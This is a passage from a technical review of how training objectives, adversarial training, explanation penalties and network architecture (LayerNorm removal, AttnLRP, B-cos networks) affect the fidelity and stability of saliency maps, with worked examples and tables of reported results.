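The supervised contrastive loss had the best deletion scores on both datasets, and on ImageNet-S50 its maps were much more stable under noise. They were also the least specific to a class, in that maps for two different classes on the same image resembled each other more than with cross-entropy. The shared shift cannot explain all of these results, because Eigen-CAM, which takes the main pattern in the feature maps and ignores the logits, also had its best deletion scores with this loss.

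The triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet-S50. Its deletion scores there were worse than cross-entropy's for both Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM (0.22 against 0.18 for Eigen-CAM). Eigen-CAM's similarity after noise fell from 0.61 to 0.45. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map was on the object in 67% of images, compared with 84% for cross-entropy and 85% for the supervised contrastive loss.

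The drop for the triplet loss is probably real, unless the test set was very small. Arrighi and colleagues considered these last figures too noisy to interpret because the reported standard deviations were between 0.36 and 0.47. But yes-or-no scores normally vary this much across individual images. For a rate of 0.84, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16} \approx 0.37$. This spread is a poor measure of the uncertainty of the average.

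The apparent advantage of the supervised contrastive loss is harder to attribute to the loss itself. The networks trained with it also saw images with random colour changes and conversion to grey, and on ImageNet-S50 blurring as well, while the cross-entropy networks saw only crops and flips. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive networks trained for 500 epochs instead of 200. These differences could easily affect how a network responds to noise or missing pixels. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge that the unequal accuracies may matter too, and that the explanations for the cross-entropy networks may be no less faithful, only harder to test by deletion. On ImageNet-S50, a developer who chose the contrastive loss would lose more than three percentage points of accuracy, and this experiment cannot confirm that the explanations would be more faithful.

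## Adversarial training, smoothing and penalties on explanations

Developers can also change the training objective to make a model harder to fool, or to shape its explanations directly. An adversarial attack alters an image so slightly that people barely notice, but in a way that makes the model's prediction wrong. Adversarial training creates such images throughout training and fits the model to them:

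$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change to the image, which may not alter any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner part is a search for the most damaging change, and the outer part is the adjustment of the weights to withstand it. Finding the exact worst change is too hard with a deep network, so developers usually approximate it by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulling back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeating this perhaps 20 or 40 times.

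### Why the gradient maps become sparse

Over a small enough range, the loss is almost linear in the pixels. The worst attack then shifts each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so that

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the gradients' absolute values. Penalties of this form tend to produce sparse solutions, as in Lasso.

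Suppose a linear score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has to reach 1 for an image with pixels $(1, 0.5)$. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$ both do this. Weight decay favours the second pair, whose squares add up to 0.8 instead of 1. But an attack that shifts each pixel by 0.1 lowers the first score by 0.1 and the second by 0.12, so adversarial training favours the first pair, which ignores the second pixel. This result depends on how the attack is limited. If the Euclidean length of the whole change were limited to 0.1, the scores would fall by 0.1 and 0.089, and adversarial training would favour the second pair.

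Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this argument for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while the attack size and the strength of weight decay shrink to zero at matched rates. The best-fitting networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

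$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}.$$

The first term is the sum of absolute gradients, averaged over the data distribution $\mu$. The second measures the complexity of $f$ by the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network of this kind that represents it. $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size.

The theorem does not cover deep networks or more than two classes. It also concerns a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses, not including cross-entropy. It establishes what the limiting classifier minimises, but not how sparse its gradients will be. With more than two classes and cross-entropy, the penalty would restrict only the differences between logits, while a gradient map usually explains a single logit.

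Experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the theorem. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity on a scale from 0, when all gradients have the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. Sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant in the theorem. Deeper networks showed the same trend, and training against attacks limited by Euclidean length did not increase sparsity, as the argument predicts. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, most gradients were close to zero but very few were exactly zero, so "sparse" is a loose description.

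A cleaner map does not necessarily explain the decision better. Lunk and colleagues mapped the logits for two incorrect classes, "goldfish" and "tennis ball", on a photograph of a hummingbird. These maps were also sparser and more structured after adversarial training. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier suggestion that a clean logit gradient can reflect what the network has learned about images in general.

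### A bound on how fast gradients change

Small gradients can still change quickly from one input to the next. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on this change for a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, and $s = w\cdot x$ and $s' = w\cdot x'$, then the gradient changes by

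$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert = |H'(s')-H'(s)|\,\lVert w\rVert .$$

By the mean value theorem, the difference between the two slopes equals $H''(\xi)(s'-s)$ for some $\xi$ between $s$ and $s'$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|s'-s| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$. Combining the two,

$$\lVert\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\rVert \le \sup_z|H''(z)|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

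The gradient can change by at most the activation's maximum curvature times the squared weight norm times the size of the input change. A sigmoid's maximum curvature is about 0.096, so with a weight norm of 2 and an input change of 0.1, the gradient can change by at most about 0.04. Doubling the weights would make this bound four times as large.

Integrated gradients have a similar bound with an extra term for the slope of $H$. Their scores can change even if the model is linear, because they depend on the distance between the input and the baseline.

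The bound does not apply to ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Attackers can exploit these jumps by making a nearly invisible change to an image that substantially alters its gradient map but barely affects the prediction. Since most image networks use ReLU, the bound is better read as a reason to try smoother models than as a prediction of how much smoothing will help.

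### Experiments with smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues tried to make gradients steadier by blurring a network's feature maps. Their smoothing block takes feature maps $A$, blurs each one with a small Gaussian filter $G$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$\mathrm{Smooth}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G(A)).$$

They compared natural training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with one smoothing block near the start of the network. The datasets were FMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The results are for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is the Gini index, and a lower relative output stability is better:

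| Dataset and measure | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| FMNIST: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST: relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
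| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

On FMNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the maps much sparser but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. On ImageNette, it lowered accuracy by more than 25 points with almost no gain in sparsity, and smoothing lowered it by another four. This loss may be avoidable, because Lunk and colleagues found that training with very small attacks made maps sparser with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training.

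When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images, explanation maps from adversarially trained networks changed less, and smoothing reduced the change further. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability. They interpret this as a trade-off in which explanations fluctuate even though the logits hardly change.

Part of this trade-off may come from the metric. It uses relative changes, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.2, and a sparse map has many scores close to zero. It also divides by the change in the logits, which adversarial training is likely to reduce. Both effects make the result look worse even when the map changes no more in absolute terms.

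Smoothing brought relative output stability closer to its natural level on FMNIST but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Other filters gave inconsistent results. For integrated gradients on FMNIST, the score was 9.19 with adversarial training alone, 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 11.94 with a median filter. The paper also gives two values for what appears to be the same smoothed CIFAR-10 network, 4.36 and 4.16, which differ by more than some of the reported improvements. Without results from several training runs, the smaller differences are hard to interpret. The experiments also did not test smoothing on its own, which could have shown whether developers can get steadier maps while losing less accuracy than with adversarial training.

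The fidelity results are mixed too. Bhusal and colleagues measured fidelity with ROAD, the deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. Adversarial training improved the score in three of six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and slightly lowered it in two. These scores also come from differently trained models, and deletion tests don't compare such models well.

People rated the maps from adversarial training and smoothing higher than those from natural training. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps for 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which model had produced each map. On a five-point scale, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for natural training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Average ratings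 of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed version the most comprehensible.

Nobody asked the students to predict an output or find an error, so these ratings do not show that they understood the models better. The higher trust is a potential problem because the adversarially trained models were about ten points less accurate than the natural ones, so a tidy map could make people more confident in a worse model.

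### Weaker effects in text models

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of robust training on a model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The first penalised the gradient of the loss. The second trained the model to give similar outputs when about 90% of the tokens were masked. The third was adversarial training, which altered the vectors that represent the tokens because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

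They trained each version with ten random seeds and compared the explanations with passages that people had marked as evidence for a code. For input-times-gradient, the overlap (an F1 score, where 100 is perfect) was 31.6 with ordinary training, 33.0 with the gradient penalty, 33.1 with masking and 31.4 with adversarial training. Adversarial training did not help, and the improvements from the gradient penalty and masking are small but probably not just variation between seeds.

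The argument for sparsity may not carry over well to text because the model represents each token as a long vector rather than one number. Pushing many of the vector's individual gradients towards zero doesn't necessarily concentrate the explanation on fewer words. The overlap also measures the explanation's agreement with people rather than its fidelity to the model.

Two earlier text studies reported better fidelity after robust training, but Edin and colleagues point out that both compared models by their average drop in deletion tests, which depends on more than the quality of the explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that adversarial training can reduce fidelity outside images, where robust features need not match patterns people recognise. Developers of text models therefore have little reason to use adversarial training to improve explanations.

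### Penalising reliance on irrelevant features

Adversarial training affects explanations as a side effect, but a developer can also add a penalty on the explanation itself. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this to stop models from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, a network may diagnose pneumonia from a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Somebody marks the irrelevant features with a mask $m$, which is 1 for those features and 0 elsewhere, and training minimises

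$$L(x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

usually with weight decay as well. The symbol $\odot$ means that each gradient is multiplied by its mask value, so only gradients on irrelevant features count. Ross and colleagues report that the resulting models generalised much better when conditions changed between training and testing.

This penalty makes sense because if the gradient for the hospital tag were zero everywhere, the output could not depend on the tag. But training penalizes the gradient only at the training examples. Let $x$ be 0 without a tag and 1 with one, and suppose the model computes $f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$. Its slope, $6x - 6x^2$, is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero even though the output is 0 without the tag and 1 with it.

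Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient in a region around each example:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\rVert .$$

In the example, looking up to 0.25 away from 0 would reveal a slope of 1.125, so the penalty would no longer be zero. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for complex models, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by sampling nearby points, by searching for the worst one as in adversarial training, or by computing an upper limit. They report 20% fewer test errors on images and text than with the best earlier methods. Marking the irrelevant features in 20% of the training examples was enough to mitigate shortcuts.

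If a new model makes fewer errors than the old one when a shortcut stops working, that is good evidence that the new model relies on the shortcut less. This result does not show that explanation methods describe the new model more faithfully.

### Training explanations to agree

Other penalties do not require marked features. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. In response, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues rewarded agreement between explanations during training in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). Their loss combines classification error with the correlation between a model's gradients and its integrated gradients, for both the raw scores and their ranks.

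On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also improved between methods not included in the loss. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, it rose from 56% to 79%. On an electricity price dataset, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Agreement would be useless if the explanations had become uninformative, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding random columns to the data. For the electricity models, a random column appeared among LIME's top five features 11.8% of the time with ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty. This rules out only the most basic failure, because an explanation can ignore random columns and still rank the real ones wrongly.

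The models also became more nearly linear, which is a plausible reason for the agreement. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along the path used by integrated gradients. But linearity cannot be the whole reason, because stronger weight decay made models similarly linear with almost no gain in agreement. Because the penalty changed the model being explained, it cannot be used to settle which of two conflicting explanations of an existing model is right.

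### Consistency in brain scans

The penalty in the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues, which rewards heatmaps for moving with the scan, is called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency. It applies a random flip or crop $T_i$ to each scan $x_i$ in a training batch. Let $M_i = T_i(g(x_i))$ be the transformed heatmap of the original scan, and $N_i = g(T_i(x_i))$ the heatmap of the transformed scan. The extra loss is

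$$L_i = -\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(M_i,N_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(M_i,N_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when $M_i$ resembles $N_i$ more than it resembles the heatmaps of other scans in the batch. Training does not use outlines of the tumours.

Akter and colleagues used 3,064 scan images from 233 patients and kept each patient's images together when they split the data. The penalty raised pointing accuracy from 27.24% to 36.02% and the share of the heatmap inside the tumour from 11.17% to 18.01%. Classification accuracy was 93.63% without the penalty and 94.87% with it, a difference too small to interpret.

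The three fidelity metrics changed inconsistently, both overall and within tumour types. For meningiomas, insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90, but deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92, but the third metric, which removes whole regions of the scan, worsened from 0.42 to 0.39.

The penalty only requires a heatmap to move with the scan, so one that always marks the edge of the skull would satisfy it as well as one that marks the tumour. With the penalty, the model was about 94% accurate for pituitary tumours, but the heatmap's highest point fell inside the tumour in only 12.67% of images. Akter and colleagues also did not measure whether heatmaps moved more consistently, although they trained for this. Some crops could keep as little as 8% of a scan, which may have removed the tumour altogether.

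### Changing the picture or the reasons

The main objection to explanation penalties is that training may improve the explanation without changing what the model relies on. This is easiest when the explanation covers only part of the network. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify film reviews. During training, they penalised differences between the words marked as justifying each label and the model's last-layer attention, the weights with which that layer combines information from different tokens.

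They then checked the model with other explanation methods. The table shows how well each method separated marked words from unmarked ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Attention rollout combines attention from all layers, and ALTI and DecompX also trace information through the whole network. The last column shows the results when training had to keep the penalty on attention rollout very low, even if classification got worse.

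| Measure | No penalty | Penalty on last-layer attention | Strict limit on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Classification score (F1) | 93.0 | 93.6 | 90.8 |

The ordinary penalty greatly improved the explanation it targeted, but the others barely changed, apart from a modest rise for ALTI. By the last layer, each token's vector contains information from other tokens. The network can therefore use unmarked words in earlier layers and still direct its final attention to the marked ones. The strict limit made classification worse but changed all the explanations, which suggests that the model relied more on the marked words.

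The ordinary penalty also slightly improved average performance on reviews from other sources. Ferreira and colleagues argue that this was probably not because the models relied more on the marked words, since other methods found little sign of greater reliance and the models that did rely on those words performed worse. The benefit is also inconsistent, as a similar penalty in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) improved average performance in only six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the language model.

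The medical coding study found the same pattern. Training attention on the marked evidence raised the overlap for attention from 36.6 to 42.2, but the overlap for input-times-gradient rose only from 31.6 to 32.0. Edin and colleagues reached an overlap of 41.5 with the ordinary model by multiplying its attention scores by its input-times-gradient scores. They suspect that the extra training mostly corrected flaws in attention as an explanation method rather than changing how the model chose codes.

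Penalties on internal concepts can also fail. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a penalty that stopped a bird classifier from relying on the background, even though the background perfectly predicted the training labels. But a penalty could stop working if, during training, the penalised concept moved to a new direction in activation space, disappeared or became nonlinear.

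Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the objection more directly by creating the shortcuts themselves. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs so that a coloured square, the type of background or an overall colour cast predicted the type of clothing. They trained some networks with a penalty on attributions outside the clothing, or on differences between the attribution and the clothing's outline. They trained others on changed images, such as ones that showed only the clothing.

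When the shortcuts no longer predicted the label, penalties on attributions improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, while training on changed images improved it by up to 4.8. The penalties had more effect on how the attributions looked, raising the share inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average. Neither approach reliably improved fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts, so all the accuracy gains may be somewhat overstated.

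A developer who can mark a shortcut in the training images can often remove it instead of penalising explanations that highlight it. This works for a square in the corner or a separate background, but not for a colour cast that also covers the object. With the colour cast, removing the background helped less and penalties on attributions compared more favourably, though their gains were still small.

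## How architecture decides which methods work

A model's architecture can stop an explanation method from running, while losses and penalties change what the method returns. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. Eleven ran on all eight, but attention rollout and a version of LRP for transformers ran only on the original vision transformer. The other networks had no attention matrix suitable for rollout, and the LRP software had no rules for their kinds of attention.

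| Method | What it needs | Where it fails or becomes distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, integrated gradients | A differentiable model | Decision trees; noisy in deep networks |
| Grad-CAM | A grid of features that feeds the logit | Models without such a grid; some newer attention layers |
| Attention rollout | Attention between all tokens | Convolutional networks; many newer image transformers |
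| LRP | A rule for every operation | Normalisation and attention, without special rules |
| Exact tree SHAP | Decision trees | Neural networks |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Models that respond arbitrarily to missing features |
| B-cos explanations | Special layers, present from training | Ordinary networks |

An attention matrix records how much information each token in a transformer takes from every other token. Rollout averages each layer's matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the information a token keeps, and then multiplies the results across layers. It doesn't use the class logits, so it gives the same map for every class.

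Exact tree SHAP works because a tree tests only a few features on the way to each leaf. Software can therefore compute the Shapley values from the leaves instead of sampling subsets of features.

### Gradients that become noisy with depth

Let $t(x)$ be $2x$ for $x$ between 0 and ½, and $2-2x$ for $x$ between ½ and 1. Two ReLU units can compute this function. Stacking ten copies keeps the output between 0 and 1 but produces a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces, with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024. Moving the input by 0.001 usually reverses the sign of the gradient, so the gradient at one point is almost useless for judging how the output behaves over a wider range.

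Real networks are less extreme, but *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found a similar effect. In a plain 50-layer network, gradients at neighbouring inputs were as unrelated as white noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserved some correlation between these gradients in a ResNet of the same depth.

LRP can reduce this noise with its γ-rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight as relevance moves back through a layer. Rao and colleagues found that LRP localised poorly at the input when γ was 0.01 or less, but well at the commonly used value of 0.25. They suspect the rule works by preserving the signs of the scores near the output, in which case the maps would depend largely on the last layers and neglect negative contributions in earlier ones.

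Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function removes the jumps in the gradient. The slope of softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 as $z$ goes from −0.01 to 0.01. The gradient of a deep network can still change sharply, because gradual changes in slope can compound across layers. LRP is less sensitive to the activation function's shape because it passes all of a unit's relevance through the function unchanged.

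### Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers rescale activations to keep training stable, which makes it hard to add up the contributions of a network's components. Suppose a layer divides a vector by its length. Component A contributes $(3, 0)$ and component B contributes $(0, 4)$, so the length is 5 and the first output is $3/5 = 0.6$. Without B, the length would be 3 and the first output would be 1, so B lowers that output by 0.4 although it adds nothing to the first coordinate. Without A, the first output would be 0, so A raises it by 0.6. The two effects add up to 0.2 instead of the actual output of 0.6.

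Gradients have a related problem. Input-times-gradient scores for such a layer add up to zero, because doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention heads and LayerNorm, the usual normalisation layer in transformers, as the main reasons that gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its remedy is to treat the divisor as a constant, which gives A 0.6 and B 0 in the example. These scores add up correctly, but they hide B's effect on the divisor.

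Removing LayerNorm altogether avoids this compromise. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor in one LayerNorm layer at a time with a fixed average and fine-tuned the model between steps, because removing every LayerNorm layer at once broke the model.

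They then tested direct logit attribution, which multiplies what a component adds to the model's final internal vector by the output weights, treating the final LayerNorm's divisor as constant. For each attention head in the smallest model, they compared this score with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's contribution from that vector. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model, 58% in a fine-tuned control that kept LayerNorm, and 0% without LayerNorm. The error must be zero without LayerNorm because the path from each head's contribution to the logits is then linear. The 49% is more informative because it shows how large the error of this common shortcut can be.

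Attribution patching did not improve. This method uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably limit its accuracy.

Removing LayerNorm worsened performance only slightly on most text. On a filtered collection of documents, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best LayerNorm model's. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because of a very small number of sequences, although its median barely changed. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. A developer could release such a model, but using it to explain the original is riskier because the two models' internals are similar, not identical.

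BatchNorm, a normalisation layer common in image networks, can affect explanations even though it is linear after training, when it uses fixed averages. Rao and colleagues found that blurring input-times-gradient maps greatly improved their localisation on VGG19, but not on a version of VGG19 with BatchNorm. They suggest that BatchNorm centres activations around zero, which makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random.

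### Attention products and AttnLRP

An attention layer computes

$$O = AV, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ all depend on the input, and $d$ is the length of each key. The output is a weighted sum of values, but the weights also come from the input, so LRP needs a way to divide credit between them. Ali and colleagues gave it all to the values, in a method now called CP-LRP.

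Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split it equally. If an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, each gets 2 of the resulting 4. The weight's share then passes back through the softmax by the rule

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = z_i\Bigl(R_i - a_i\sum_j R_j\Bigr),$$

where $z_i$ is the number that enters the softmax, $a_i$ the weight that comes out and $R_i$ that weight's relevance. Another equal split divides the result between queries and keys. The softmax rule doesn't keep the total constant. If every $z_i$ is zero, the weights are equal but the rule returns no relevance, because Achtibat and colleagues treat that default as a bias that no token explains. For normalisation, they keep the constant divisor.

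They measured fidelity by the area between two deletion curves, one removing the least relevant parts first and the other the most relevant. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
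| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP had the best score in every column, but for different reasons in the vision and language models. On the vision transformer, adding the γ-rule to CP-LRP produced nearly all of the improvement, so reducing noise mattered much more than the new attention rules. Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise in the language models and did not use the γ-rule there, so the improvement over CP-LRP came from the new rules.

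AttnLRP also inherits LRP's dependence on the steps a network uses to compute its output. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. If it multiplied all three in one step, Achtibat and colleagues' rule for a three-way product would give each input 8. In the paper's test, two small attention networks without softmax computed the same function in different orders, and their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

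They also compared each token's LRP score with the change in the logit when they masked only that token. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. This is evidence against AttnLRP only if the goal is to measure the effect of removing a single word, because single removals count joint effects more than once.

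LRP needs a rule for every new component, and developers of LRP software have sometimes left components out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions did not pass relevance through the blocks between attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions ignored positional encoding, the part of a transformer that records the order of tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to the basic operations that the software already records to compute gradients. This should make new architectures easier to support, but the scores could still depend on the order of multiplication.

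### B-cos networks

Developers can instead build the network so that it supplies its own attribution. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the usual weighted sum $w^\top x$ with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat w^\top x\;\lvert\cos(x, \hat w)\rvert^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a number that the developer chooses, often 2. The cosine is 1 when the input and weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the input $(3, 4)$ and $B = 2$, the weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ align perfectly and give 5. The weights $(1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.6 and give $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. Large outputs therefore require weights that resemble the input, which pushes training towards such weights.

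Once the input is fixed, each cosine is just a number, so every layer acts as a matrix. Multiplying the matrices gives one linear map for the whole network:

$$f(x) = W_L(a_L)\cdots W_2(a_2)\,W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x,$$

where $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$. The explanation for a class multiplies each input value by its entry in that class's row of $W(x)$, and these contributions add up to the logit. ReLU networks without bias terms also collapse in this way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the idea to networks that process graphs, notes that their weights do not generally have the same meaning as a measure of alignment.

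Böhle and colleagues removed the biases (added constants) from their networks because these would contribute to the logit without appearing in the explanation. They treated normalisation and attention as further matrices that depend on the input. The table compares their networks with conventional ones on ImageNet, using the grid pointing game to measure localisation. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were tested on grids of nine images, where a map spread evenly over the grid scores 11%. The vision transformers (ViT) were tested on grids of four, where an even map scores 25%.

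| Network | B-cos accuracy | Change from conventional, points | Localisation: B-cos explanation | Integrated gradients, B-cos network | Integrated gradients, conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90% | 58% | 27% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5% | −1.4 | 86% | 45% | 28% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 | 70% | 32% | 23% |
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 70% | 58% | 40% |
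| ViT-Base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 75% | 55% | 42% |
| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers first | 77.1% | +0.3 | 87% | 58% | 42% |

The loss of accuracy ranged from zero to ten points, and among the transformers, the smallest lost the most. The B-cos architecture also improved localisation by integrated gradients, a post-hoc method.

The linear map is exact for one input, but it does not predict what happens when the input changes. With the weights $(1, 0)$ above, the contributions are 1.8 and 0, which add up to the output. Setting the second input to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, even though that input's contribution was 0, because the remaining input aligns perfectly with the weights. For vision transformers, the explanation also omits what the positional encoding contributes.

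Some B-cos networks also learned to draw positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image and to use the object as evidence against the wrong classes. The explanations showed this accurately but were hard to read. Böhle and colleagues largely fixed the problem by changing the training targets so that the networks no longer had to give wrong classes strongly negative logits.

### The same method on different architectures

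Nishankar and colleagues used the same 1,000 photographs to explain every network. "Peak in box" is the share of photographs in which the attribution map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. A random point would fall inside the box about 60% of the time. "Share on object" is the share of the attribution inside the object's exact outline, and a map that spread attribution evenly would score 18%. VarGrad measures how much gradients vary between noisy copies of an image. Swin restricts attention to small windows, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

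| Measure | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: peak in box | 98% | 93% | 100% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM: share on object | 58% | 56% | 51% | 27% |
| VarGrad: share on object | 58% | 40% | 39% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM: change after slight noise (lower is better) | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

Grad-CAM is a reasonable choice for Swin but a poor one for EfficientViT, even though both provide a seven-by-seven grid of features. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that EfficientViT's linear attention spreads information across the whole grid. They found flatter features in EfficientViT, but checked only 20 images. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a change of 0.09, but the peak of its map fell inside the bounding box only 64% of the time, barely more often than a random point would.

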